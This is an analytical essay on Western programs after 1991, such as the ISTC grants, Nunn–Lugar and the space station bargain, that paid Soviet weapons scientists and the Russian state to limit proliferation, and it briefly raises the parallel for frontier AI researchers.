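# Bringing Former Rivals into Joint Projects to Stop Weapons Expertise Spreading: Russia after 1991 and the Question of AI Researchers

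## The Soviet weapons workforce in 1991 and the ways the West brought it in

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and a workforce that knew how to build more. Western governments feared proliferation, the spread of weapons, or of the knowledge and parts needed to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Part of their response was inclusion, which meant giving their former rival's state, firms and scientists a paid or shared role in joint projects. During the 1990s the United States, Europe and Japan paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, Russia joined the International Space Station, and Western companies went into business with Soviet rocket makers and hired Soviet research teams. A similar question now is whether such payments to the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems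 of the day, could keep a rival state's expertise from spreading.

### How many people, and how many with critical knowledge

Estimates of the nuclear workforce differ by a factor of five hundred or more because they cover different people. In January 1992, CIA director Robert Gates told the Senate that nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked on the production of nuclear weapons, and that one or two thousand of them could design one. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (Kosminsky, 1992), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported that testimony and gave an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience of producing plutonium or enriching uranium, the two routes to the explosive material of a bomb. *The Missing Link?* (Zinberg, 1995), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gave a range of 2,000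 to 6,000 people with nuclear weapons skills, and noted that the number is much higher if it includes the engineers who assembled the weapons.

Western programs tried to reach a middle group, larger than the few thousand but much smaller than the million. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), a Moscow body that later funded civilian research by weapons scientists, estimated that Russia's core research effort in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons employed 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. It estimated that another 40,000 to 50,000 people knew things a hostile state might want. Both figures appear in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a review by scientists who advise the US government. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits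 for Congress, repeated an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 "highly trained senior weapons scientists" across the former Soviet Union. That range is about the size of the ISTC's two groups combined, so it can hardly be a count of people with critical knowledge. The estimate also came from officials of the science centers that paid these scientists, and the State Department had no complete information of its own on how many there were or where they worked.

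The numbers for the other weapons are rougher. At their peak, the Soviet chemical and biological programs employed tens of thousands of people at more than a hundred facilities. In 2000, as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers remained at the biological institutes, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons*. The range for missiles is too wide to plan with. Kosminsky repeated a press estimate that "tens or even hundreds of thousands" of people had skills useful to a country trying to build them.

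The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994) ranked nuclear and ballistic missile specialists as probably the greatest worry. Chemists and biologists could more easily find other work because their skills had obvious civilian uses.

The danger depends mostly on which specialists go to work for states such as Iran or Libya, and little on the size of the whole workforce. Zinberg argued that if five specialists go to work for either country, the damage is the same whether 100 or 100,000 emigrate. Who those five are matters partly because of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and in teams and cannot get from documents. A designer may know why a part has a certain shape, while a technician knows how to machine it without cracking it. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, therefore argued that a list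 of top scientists was too narrow, since skilled technicians, retirees and even administrative staff could supply sensitive information. The small estimates cover the few thousand people who could design a bomb or make its material, but a buyer might learn something useful from many more.

### What happened to orders and pay

The weapons elite had lived well by Soviet standards. Many worked in ten closed cities that appeared on no official map, including Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the homes of the two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The state provided housing and supplies there, and the secret police controlled who could travel.

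Weapons orders fell almost at once. Kosminsky reported that Russia planned to halve weapons procurement in 1992 from the last Soviet budget, and that US intelligence officials expected spending on military research and development to drop by about 30 percent. The National Research Council found that by the mid-1990s many research institutes had only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets. Managers at Arzamas-16 claimed that its state budget had shrunk to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level, but they had let few people go. The staff fell from about 25,000 to 20,000, while some other institutes lost half of theirs. By these figures, state money per employee at Arzamas-16 had fallen to roughly a third.

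As a result, a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month in the mid-1990s, when paid at all, while the Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1994 that a scientist needed $300 to $400 a month to live on. Staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 went unpaid for two months in the spring of 1993, until protest rallies at both laboratories got payments restarted. Around that time, a scientist with a Doctor of Sciences, a research degree well above a Western PhD, earned less than a railroad conductor, and managers told scientists to grow vegetables to supplement their food. Institutes that won new grants or contracts seldom raised salaries and instead used the money to pay overdue wages.

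### The buyers Western governments feared

Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya came up repeatedly in Western discussions. Kosminsky added Syria and terrorist groups. According to press reports in early 1992, agents of Iran and Libya were trying to recruit Soviet experts, though the CIA could not confirm at the time that anyone had sold a weapon or nuclear material.

The evidence of specific foreign approaches to Russian weapons laboratories and their workers is mixed, and some of it comes from people with a reason to alarm the West. In June 1993, just after the pay protests, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, Vladimir Belugin, claimed that Iraq had offered his laboratory $2 billion for a warhead. He gave no proof, and in the same remarks he complained that little American aid had arrived. Months before, he had said that no worker had left Arzamas despite proposals from the Middle East.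 The Office of Technology Assessment, which collected both statements, treated the claim about Iraq with caution but took the change of tone among Russian officials seriously.

The evidence for North Korea is clearer. In December 1992 Russian authorities stopped more than 50 rocket specialists from the Makeyev Design Bureau, a leading missile developer, at a Moscow airport as they set out for jobs in North Korea. But all of them held the necessary visas, and the timing of the arrests led the same analysts to suspect a sting.

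Iran was a different kind of buyer because it could deal openly with the Russian government. In February 1995 Russia announced the sale of at least two nuclear power plants to Iran, and 150 Iranians were due to travel to Russia to study nuclear engineering. Zinberg thought the implications for proliferation "very serious". Grants to underpaid physicists could not prevent a sale that the state itself had approved. Western governments therefore had two problems, desperate individuals and a government short of hard currency, and each required different people to accept Western money.

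### Four channels

#### Payments to the state

The main American instrument was the Nunn–Lugar amendment of 1991, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programs. Congress provided $400 million in each of the first three years to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan dismantle weapons, guard nuclear material and stop expertise from leaking. Spending was slow at first. By March 1994 the US government had committed only $117 million of the $1.2 billion that Congress had authorized, and many Russian scientists and politicians had come to believe that the program existed to help American industry and disarm the Russian army. The program nevertheless continued and grew, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2005) put annual spending at over $900 million across three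 departments.

The space station was the most explicit bargain with the Russian state. NASA paid the Russian Space Agency for work on a joint station, and in return Washington hoped Russia would show restraint in what it sold abroad, above all by following the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is a 1987 agreement among states to restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. It is not a treaty, but US law required sanctions for sales that broke its rules, even against a country that had never joined.

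#### Grants to scientists

Some programs bypassed the ministries and paid researchers directly. The main example, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), sent money to weapons scientists' own bank accounts for work on civilian projects. Around 2000, according to GAO, a senior scientist received $20 to $22 tax free for each day of this work, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The governments funding the grants hoped that scientists with a decent income would have no reason to sell what they knew.

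They also hoped to move weapons specialists into permanent civilian jobs, which was harder. The US Department of Energy set up two programs to create civilian work for them, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) in 1994 and the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 1998, although the second did not pay scientists directly. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* distinguishes "engagement", meaning short-term income from joint research, from "redirection", meaning a permanent job outside the weapons complex. A program can succeed at engagement and fail at redirection, so the two need separate scores.

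#### Joint ventures with rocket makers

In 1993 the American aerospace company Lockheed formed a venture with two Russian firms, Khrunichev and Energia, to sell commercial satellite launches on Khrunichev's Proton rocket. The customers' money went to companies, and Lockheed wanted to profit from a cheap and proven launcher. A calculation in Kosminsky shows how attractive Russian rockets looked at the time. The planned American space station could be launched on perhaps four flights of the giant Energia booster, compared with seventeen Space Shuttle flights.

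The US government had its own reason to allow such business. It controlled access to the American launch market and opened it to Russia in 1993, apparently partly in exchange for Russia's agreement to withhold rocket technology from India. A rocket maker with Western customers also stood to lose business if its government's relations with the United States broke down.

#### Jobs in foreign company laboratories

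Some Western firms hired experts who stayed in Russia. In 1992 the American computer maker Sun Microsystems contracted a Moscow team under Boris Babayan, whose Elbrus computers had served Soviet missile defense. Zinberg noted that foreign firms were setting up research institutes in Russia, and that many of the staff came from government institutes and military establishments.

The firms wanted skilled workers at low wages, and Russian wages were very low. Kosminsky cited an unpublished study from a US national laboratory, which calculated that the salary of one good American scientist, about $100,000 a year, could pay roughly 1,000 skilled Russian technicians. He conceded that this was probably optimistic, since Russians would soon ask for more. Any benefit for nonproliferation was a by-product, because companies chose the people most useful to them, and a good programmer was not necessarily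 someone Iraq or North Korea would have wanted to recruit.

### Timeline

- 1991: In November Congress passes the Nunn–Lugar amendment. The Soviet Union dissolves in December.
- 1992: The United States, Germany and Russia propose the ISTC in February. In November the United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan sign the agreement, but opponents in the Russian parliament hold it up.
- 1993: In July Russia agrees to keep rocket production technology from India. In December Russia and the United States formalize their partnership on the space station.
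- 1994: The ISTC formally opens in March. The Department of Energy begins the IPP.
- 1995: Russia joins the MTCR.
- 1998: The Department of Energy begins the Nuclear Cities Initiative. The first module of the space station, which Khrunichev built with American money, reaches orbit.
- 2000: Congress passes the Iran Nonproliferation Act. Its Section 6 bars US space station payments to Russia unless the president certifies Russian restraint.
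- 2002: The Department of Energy merges its two programs for weapons scientists.
- 2010: Russia announces that it will leave the ISTC, which moves its headquarters to Kazakhstan in 2015.
- 2013: The original Nunn–Lugar agreement with Russia expires, and a narrower one replaces it.
- 2022 to the present: After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments and firms end most of their remaining joint work with Russia. The space station continues, with a Russian commitment to take part until 2028.

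## The case for paying weapons scientists to stay at home

Supporters of the grants saw them as insurance, since research contracts were cheap and even a few defections could be disastrous. Congress took the money for Nunn and Lugar's programs from the defense budget, and according to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), supporters called such spending "defense by other means". Also in 1996, the Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee on which Nunn was the senior Democrat judged the ISTC "critical in the effort to provide challenging civilian alternatives" for weapons scientists.

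### The insurance argument

Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, made the fullest case. Both men had a stake in it. Victor Alessi was the first American on the ISTC's governing board, Ronald Lehman chaired the board, and they were asking Washington for more money. In their account, most weapons scientists wanted to stay in Russia and needed only enough income to do so, and the grants let them stay "with dignity and with a living wage". They admitted that "some people have their price" and claimed only that the center was a "safety valve" against a mass departure. Their argument therefore covers people who would sell their knowledge because they were poor, but not those who would sell it anyway for a high enough offer.

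Such a program would be worth its cost under a wide range of assumptions. According to GAO, the United States appropriated $227 million for the science centers in Russia and Ukraine from 1994 to May 2001. If one successful defection would eventually cost the United States $100 billion in defenses, sanctions or war, the centers would pay for themselves by cutting the chance of such a defection by about a quarter of a percentage point. But nobody could observe that chance, with or without the grants, so one could use the same reasoning to defend a budget several times as large.

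The case also rested on morale and contact with the West. Soviet weapons scientists had lost their standing along with their pay, and the National Research Council committee thought that demoralized people were easier to lure abroad. Scientists whose grants had passed review in several countries could see that their work still mattered. The committee also "strongly" believed that more contact with Western colleagues made scientists less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. This is plausible, but the committee did not compare scientists with and without such contacts.

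Contact also let foreigners see inside institutes that had been closed to them. American weapons laboratories began exchange visits with their Russian counterparts almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved, drawing on relationships from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. Alessi and Lehman noted that these visits helped Washington judge how badly off the Russian scientists were. The laboratories couldn't pay the scientists on any scale, but the ISTC could, and its funding came with a right of inspection.

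An international body also had a political advantage over an American one. Russia had a seat on the board, provided the offices and paid for its own staff at the center, which made it harder for Russian critics to say that a foreign power was exploiting a weak country. Alessi and Lehman claimed that the center kept working when other American initiatives froze, for example during President Yeltsin's illnesses. They thought this was partly because few Russians had heard of the center.

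### Getting the center open

Germany first proposed an international program of this kind in 1991. The four founding parties then lost time translating the agreement into every official language of the European Community, and by the signing in November 1992 Yeltsin and the Russian parliament, the Supreme Soviet, were in open conflict. As many as five parliamentary committees took up the agreement. According to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), opponents argued that diplomatic status would let the center's staff spy without fear of punishment, that its currency privileges would invite illegal dealing, and that the agreement did too little to protect Russian inventions. They also objected that the audit rules, a feature Western supporters valued, would give foreigners access to highly sensitive sites.

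Parliament never ratified the agreement. Yeltsin dissolved the Supreme Soviet in October 1993, and in December the four parties signed a protocol that let the center operate provisionally. Glenn Schweitzer, who came from the US National Academy of Sciences to be its first director, had spent the wait negotiating for offices, hiring staff and preparing proposals. The Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, whose scientists stood to gain the most, gave him space in one of its Moscow institutes. These preparations allowed the board to approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting in March 1994.

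### How a project worked

The rules come from the founding agreement and the statute that the board adopted in March 1994. The National Research Council reprinted both, as the National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996) and the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). In practice a project passed through these stages:

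1. **Application.** Any person, institution or government could submit a proposal. A typical one came from a lead institute such as Arzamas-16, working with several others. It set out the purpose of the research, the expected results, the duration and the costs.

2. **Weapons background.** The proposal named the scientists and gave their specialties and experience. The ISTC itself fixed no minimum share of weapons scientists and left that to the countries that paid. In 1996 the United States required that 60 percent of a project's staff have weapons-related experience. Two years later Alessi and Lehman described a looser practice, in which the United States wanted a majority when it paid alone but would accept less than half when it shared the cost.

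3. **Consent of the home government.** The center had to have written consent from the state where the work would take place before the board could approve anything. That consent also had to cover access for auditors.

4. **Review.** Each founding party had members on a scientific committee, who could commission up to three outside opinions on a proposal and had 30 days to report. In Washington the State Department also sent proposals to the national laboratories for a technical judgment, and to the defense, energy and arms control agencies for a policy judgment. It checked separately whether the research had military uses. The center's own review in 1996 found the committee's deadlines "difficult or impossible" to meet.

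5. **Funding.** The funding parties approved projects by consensus, and Russia took no part in that vote because it had already given or refused its consent. Each funder chose the projects it wanted to pay for, so no country's money went into a common pool.

6. **Contract and payment.** The center signed an agreement with the institute and then paid the scientists directly and tax free. The institute could take up to 10 percent of direct costs for overhead, not counting equipment and travel, and no profit. Russia also bore the cost of the scientists' health care and housing and the upkeep of the buildings.

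7. **Audit.** The center and the funding country could inspect the work on at least 20 days' notice, or on terms set in the contract. The institute had to keep its records for up to two years after the project ended. If it broke the terms, it had to return the money and equipment on demand.

8. **Ownership.** The institute owned any invention worldwide. The funding country normally received an exclusive, royalty-free license to exploit it commercially at home, and the inventors received at least 15 percent of any royalties the institute earned.

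The center's best feature was that it paid scientists by depositing money in their own accounts. These deposits were hard to divert, whereas money sent through a ministry or an institute director might have gone elsewhere. Directors could still cut a grant holder's regular salary and research money to keep pay roughly equal among employees, in which case part of the benefit went to colleagues who might have had no weapons knowledge.

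The pay was modest. Around 2000, senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, so one who spent half of a 220-day working year on a project made about $2,300, or a little under $200 a month. On average, scientists worked half-time on projects. The committee approved, partly because even part-time support encouraged openness, but the arrangement also meant that most scientists stayed on the staff of institutes that did weapons work. ISTC officials answered that they had only ever meant to stop Russians from working on other countries' weapons, not on Russia's own.

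Declarations of weapons experience were harder to check. The committee believed that the roughly 1,200 grant holders at Arzamas-16 came from the weapons field, but it admitted that this was "hard to verify", even though everyone knew the laboratory's purpose. Directors elsewhere had an obvious reason to describe as many people as possible as weapons scientists, and auditors later found this problem in a parallel US Energy Department program.

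Inspection worked, within limits set by the Russian government, which could keep foreigners out of an institute by withholding consent. The contract specified which rooms, records and staff the auditors could see. Even so, staff at Arzamas-16 complained that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were intrusive and might be looking for secrets. The center also had few people to do the work. In 1995–96 each of its managers monitored about 16 projects, and each project needed at least one site visit a year to be monitored effectively.

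The foreign collaborators were a weaker part of the design. Many applicants named Western partners, but the grant paid nothing toward those partners' travel, and many of the partners seem to have done little more than make one short visit a year. Researchers at Arzamas-16 and two other institutes told the committee that the Americans who had enthusiastically backed their proposals then took little part in the work. This matters for the argument about contact, because a scientist who saw an American colleague for two days a year had not really joined an international community.

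### What it cost and whom it reached

By mid-1996 the United States had contributed $64 million to the center, the European Union $53.5 million and Japan $17 million. The first $49 million of the American share came from the Nunn–Lugar budget, about 3 percent of the $1.5 billion that Congress had provided for Nunn–Lugar programs. By March 1996 the center had funded 236 projects, which had provided some pay to about 12,500 scientists and engineers.

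Alessi and Lehman reported that by July 1998 there were 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, with 21,000 participants at almost 300 institutes. The average project received roughly $320,000 over 30 months. The total was about $8,300 per participant over four years, including equipment and overhead, which is less than a tenth of what one good American scientist cost in a single year.

Alessi and Lehman pointed out that 21,000 was more than the number of scientists at the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories combined. The comparison overstates the center's reach, because the center's figure includes anyone who drew any salary from a grant, including technical staff with no weapons background. In the center's breakdown for 1995, 63 percent of participants came from nuclear weapons work, 16 percent from missiles, 7 percent from chemical and biological weapons, and 14 percent from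 other fields.

Such counts are still cited. *International Collaboration to Strengthen Domestic Critical Minerals Efforts* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, presents the Nunn–Lugar programs as a model for joint work on minerals. It cites an official tally of 22,000 former weapons scientists employed over the programs' first 25 years. The ISTC alone claimed almost that many after four years, so the two numbers probably measure different things. Neither measures how many people would otherwise have sold their knowledge.

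### The 1996 assessment

The best early evidence comes from the National Research Council, which studied the center at the Pentagon's request. A ten-member committee, drawn mainly from industry, universities and the national laboratories, traveled to Russia in November 1995, and smaller groups returned in May 1996. Members visited or met representatives of 13 institutes with ISTC grants and spoke to about 100 scientists. One group went to Arzamas-16, and another to a former biological weapons institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow.

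The committee wasn't fully independent of what it was judging. The Nunn–Lugar budget paid for the study and had also supplied the ISTC's first American money. The center's staff helped arrange the visits, and its first director had come from the academy to which the National Research Council belongs. The people interviewed were mostly grant holders and their managers, who had reason to want the grants to continue. All this should lower a reader's confidence in the committee's praise, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, and the committee did report unwelcome ones.

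The committee found that the ISTC had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists meaningful civilian work, and it saw no evidence that ISTC money had paid for military research. The ISTC supplied anywhere from under 2 percent to half of the budget at the institutes the committee visited. The committee recommended that American funding continue until at least 2003, when Washington had planned to stop, and probably beyond.

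The committee was less impressed in two areas. The center had had only "limited success" in moving Russian science toward a market economy, partly because Russian industry had no capital to buy new technology. The committee also thought that a 7 percent share for chemical and biological specialists was too small for the threat. At Obolensk the staff had halved since 1990, and many of the best scientists had left. The remaining researchers "did not know, or would not say" where they had gone. The committee gathered that they had emigrated to the West or changed professions. It heard nothing to suggest that any had gone to a hostile state, but it had no proof either way.

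The committee found no data showing that anyone with crucial weapons expertise had fled to a hostile country. It gave the ISTC only part of the credit, because the Russian government still controlled the movements of people with security clearances, and most of these scientists wanted to work in their own country. The two nuclear weapons laboratories received the most grants, which makes sense because their staff knew the most. But the committee judged that the government's controls and the town's remoteness made recruitment less likely at one of the two, Arzamas-16, than elsewhere. The grants there may have helped prevent something that was already unlikely.

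In the National Research Council's *Conclusion* (1996), the committee acknowledged the limits of any such center, warning that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's' could cause damage" and that the ISTC "cannot by itself prevent determined espionage". A scientist could pass on secrets during a trip abroad or over the internet without emigrating. Fuchs, the physicist who gave American and British bomb secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, is perhaps a stronger example than the committee intended, because he acted from communist conviction and a better salary would not have changed his mind. The committee still thought the center could realistically reduce the incentive to sell secrets, a much more modest aim than preventing proliferation. That is a fair reading of its evidence.

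### Ukraine, Iraq and Libya

Ukraine did not want to take part in the Moscow-based ISTC, so it got its own center. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine signed the *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (National Research Council 1996) in October 1993, and the Kyiv center began work in 1995. Its terms closely followed the ISTC's, with written consent from the host government, tax-free pay and a right of audit. The founders added one aim, dealing with the consequences of nuclear reactor accidents, which in Ukraine meant Chernobyl. The Kyiv center was much smaller than the ISTC, and it was only beginning to sign contracts when the council's committee visited in May 1996. The committee urged Washington to appoint its staff there quickly.

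By the early 2000s the emergency in Russia had eased, and the American program changed its purpose. *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise* (2004), a White House budget office review of the State Department's work, described a shift toward helping institutes support themselves so that they could "graduate" from American aid. The ISTC had prepared for this in 1997 by letting companies sponsor research through it, with the same tax exemptions. Audits had also become more regular, with American government auditors examining at least 15 percent of current projects each year. Around 2006, however, they had to cancel audits in Uzbekistan because its government did not help with their visas.

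The same review describes how the model spread beyond the former Soviet Union, which Congress had made possible in 2000 by lifting a restriction on where the money could go. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a State Department team in the American-led occupation authority worked to design a program for Iraqi weapons scientists. American and British officials planned another for Libya, which had agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programs. The argument was again that other countries might recruit these scientists. Reports indicated that Iran and possibly others had approached Iraqi specialists, and the reviewers considered the Libyans similarly vulnerable to recruitment.

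Conditions in Russia had been different. The ISTC paid people who still had jobs in working institutes, under a government that agreed to the payments and controlled the scientists' movements. In Iraq, the invasion had removed the government. The review gave no results for either country because both programs were still being designed. It rated the State Department's effort as a whole "moderately effective" and found that the department had to do more to show that the scientists it had paid remained in peaceful work.

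## The case for buying state restraint with a place on the space station

The Clinton administration hoped that a place on the space station would restrain the Russian state itself, which research grants could not do. Officials reasoned that the Russian government would police its exporters if the country earned more from joint space work than from selling missile technology, and stood to lose that work if the sales continued.

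The exchange was plausible because Energia and Khrunichev, the companies with the most to gain from a joint station, also built military spacecraft and missile parts. The reward would therefore go to some of the same firms that could sell missile technology. Roald Sagdeev, a former head of Soviet space science who had moved to the University of Maryland, made the public case in 1993 with his colleague Michael Nacht. They argued that the project would bring the Russian government hard currency, protect its prestige while it cut its nuclear arsenal, and give engineers an alternative to working for "third world despots". *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar 2001), a NASA-funded study, found that supporters inside the US government had used much the same reasoning.

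For the plan to work, the payments had to be worth more to Russia than the sales, and Moscow had to be able to stop a company that preferred to sell. Russia also had to believe that Washington would withdraw the money if the sales went ahead. A dispute over rocket engines for India tested the plan before the first payment.

### Russia's contract with India

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space program, agreed to supply India's space agency with two cryogenic rocket stages and the technology to make more. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which stay liquid only at extremely low temperatures. India wanted the stages for a new rocket that would carry heavy satellites to high orbits.

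The United States considered the sale a breach of the MTCR. The US law that required sanctions for such sales dated only from November 1990, according to an opinion article in The Week, an Indian magazine. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in the Indian agency's launch vehicle office, later said that he had warned colleagues the weakened Soviet Union would give in to American pressure, and that nobody had listened. In May 1992 the United States barred trade with both Glavkosmos and the Indian agency for two years. Russia, which had inherited the contract, did not cancel it.

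Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the sale when they met in Vancouver in April 1993. In a memorandum before the summit, Secretary of State Warren Christopher (1993) had advised Clinton to find out how far Yeltsin could cooperate on missile exports. At dinner on 3 April, Clinton proposed a joint council on energy and space that would help Russia earn hard currency, according to the declassified White House record, *Working Dinner with President Boris Yeltsin* (1993). Vice President Al Gore would lead it for the United States, and Yeltsin chose his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, to lead it for Russia.

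The next morning Yeltsin said that Russia could not go back completely on a Soviet contract. He suggested delivering the engines without the technology, and in return he wanted an agreement giving Russia access to the commercial space launch market, according to the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993). His proposal was close to the settlement the two governments eventually reached. He did not mention the space station in that exchange.

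His negotiators were less flexible and told the Americans that they could not stop or suspend the deal. Chernomyrdin's planned June visit fell through at the last minute because of the dispute.

### The agreements of 1993

When the two presidents met again, in Tokyo on 10 July, a deadline for new American sanctions was days away. The White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993) records Clinton telling Yeltsin that Russia had much to gain from space launches and "Space projects to be discussed". Yeltsin replied, "The Freedom project", using the name of the planned American station. He said he had fired his negotiators and put Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, in charge. He proposed that Russia send India no technology before 1 January and that the United States impose no sanctions in the meantime. Clinton asked for the new team to come to Washington the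 following week so that he could report progress and extend the deadline.

The two sides reached agreement on 15 July. A day later the Russian Foreign Ministry told India's ambassador that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from transferring the technology. It invoked the contract's *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control stop it from performing. On 20 July Koptev announced in Washington that Russia would follow the MTCR and sell India finished engines but no further technology or production equipment.

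Koptev's appointment probably mattered a good deal, because his agency stood to receive NASA's money while Glavkosmos stood to lose a contract. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, Glavkosmos officials insisted Koptev had no authority to change the contract and said they would keep fulfilling it until the government decided otherwise. Even a spokesman for Koptev's agency said the delegation had only initialed the agreement. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament and a rival of Yeltsin, called scrapping the contract "a national disgrace", and parliament claimed the right to ratify Russia's entry to the MTCR. Yeltsin's dissolution of parliament that autumn removed the body most likely to block the deal.

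On 2 September Gore and Chernomyrdin signed a memorandum in which Russia agreed to apply the MTCR's standards to its missile-related exports. The same day they announced a joint space station, a larger Russian share of the commercial launch market and $400 million in American payments over four years. The White House's *US-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993) credited the July settlement with clearing the way for cooperation in space. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) reports that John Gibbons, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in October 1993 that the negotiations had produced a "key understanding" on Russia's commitment to the MTCR.

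The station's other partners, Canada, Japan and nine European countries, still had to agree. On 6 December they decided to invite Russia, according to a joint statement by the Space Station Partnership (1993). On 16 December, in Moscow, the United States and Russia signed the $400 million contract that Gore had announced in September. Communists and ultranationalists had done unexpectedly well in Russia's parliamentary election the previous Sunday, and the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Joins Space Station Project; U.S. Shuttle to Include Cosmonaut* described the signing as part of an effort to shore up Yeltsin.

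The contract paid for Shuttle–Mir, a program in which American astronauts would live on Russia's Mir space station and the Space Shuttle would dock with it. A 1992 agreement between the two space agencies had planned one three-month American stay, as the Moscow Times' *U.S. Russia Space Trips Planned* reported at the time. The enlarged program provided for two years of American stays and up to ten dockings.

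The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, put NASA's planned purchases from Russia, including other space goods and services, at nearly $650 million over four years. It called this by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian institutions. NASA normally exchanged no money with foreign partners because it believed partners who paid their own way were more committed. Squassoni and Smith put the payments from 1994 to 1998 at about $800 million. Russia formally joined the MTCR in 1995.

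### What Russia gave up and what it got

Published values for the India contract range from about $120 million to $400 million. The Week gives the original price as 235 crore rupees (2.35 billion), or $120 million, for two stages and the technology. India also had the option to buy three more stages. At the same price per stage, including the technology, five stages would have cost $300 million, so the option could account for much of the gap. The larger figures also look like estimates of potential sales. The Christian Science Monitor called its $350 million an estimate, and Squassoni and Smith wrote that the sale was "potentially worth" $400 million. Some of the difference remains unexplained, and Russian officials and their critics had no obvious reason to quote the lowest number.

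Koptev defended the decision to the Russian parliament in commercial terms. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), he said that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. This comparison overstated the loss, because Russia kept part of the contract. In March 1994 it agreed to sell India four engines without the technology, with three more to follow if needed. But analysts warned that India might seek as much as $500 million in compensation, and *Pravda* asked who would deal with Russia again if it was "so dependent on Uncle Sam".

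If the contract was worth $120 million, the Shuttle–Mir money alone was more than three times as much. If it was worth $400 million, the two were equal, and Russia needed another reason to switch, which the launch market provided. The Office of Technology Assessment considered access to that market one of Russia's most important motives for accepting the MTCR. The September 1993 agreement allowed Russia eight commercial launches to geostationary orbit through 2000, and by the end of 1994 Lockheed's venture with the Russian rocket makers reportedly had contracts and options worth more than $1 billion. Since Yeltsin had asked for launch access in April, the station was probably the smaller inducement.

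The timing suggests that the offers made a difference. Sanctions alone had not changed Russia's position in the eleven months before Vancouver, and Russia settled about three months after Clinton and Yeltsin began bargaining over space work. But new sanctions were also due in July, so the offers do not fully explain the settlement. The Congressional Research Service (2000) likewise called the link between space cooperation and the MTCR "a significant factor" in reaching the agreements.

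### The other reasons for inviting Russia

The administration also needed to save the space station. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had voted only 216 to 215 to keep the program. The project was estimated to cost $30 billion, and the White House was already trying to shrink it. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, NASA officials said that starting from Russia's Mir could let construction begin in 1996, up to two years sooner. Mark Albrecht, who had run space policy under President Bush, called the plan "a radical departure" but thought the alternative might have been cancellation. In 1994 the House approved the station, with Russia as a partner, by more than a hundred votes.

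Russia also had experience that NASA lacked. The Soviet Union had operated six Salyut space stations and kept Mir in orbit since 1986, while the United States had not had a station since Skylab in the mid-1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that with Russian participation the redesigned station would be ready 15 months earlier, hold six people instead of four, and have more electrical power.

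The White House also wanted to support Yeltsin. According to Logsdon and Millar, staff preparing for the April summit wanted a dramatic gesture toward him and took up Russian space leaders' suggestion that the two countries merge their station programs.

In public, officials put nonproliferation first. *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (Pitts, 1993) reports that a senior official ranked the missile memorandum "at the top of the list" of the September agreements. According to *U.S.-Russia Space Station Project Risks "Worth Taking"* (Fuller, 1994), James Collins of the State Department told a House subcommittee in April 1994 that Russia's acceptance of the MTCR "established the basis" for closer cooperation. Both reports came from the US government's information service, and Collins was defending an unpopular budget item. The private records are better evidence. They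 show Clinton raising the India sale and Russia's prospects in space together, before there was any agreement to defend.

Nonproliferation was therefore a real condition of the deal, and it delayed the announcement until Russia had given way on India. But the administration probably would not have invited Russia for that reason alone. The station's cost and its near-defeat in Congress seem enough to explain why NASA wanted a partner with a working station.

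The agreement served several motives, which made it easier to reach but harder to enforce. Once NASA's schedule depended on Russian hardware, stopping the payments would also hurt NASA, and it became more dependent when its astronauts later relied on Russian Soyuz capsules. Collins told the subcommittee that officials were preparing alternatives in case Russia withdrew, and also that an American withdrawal would strengthen Russian hardliners. He was in effect telling Congress that carrying out a threat to leave would hurt American interests.

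### What the India settlement prevented

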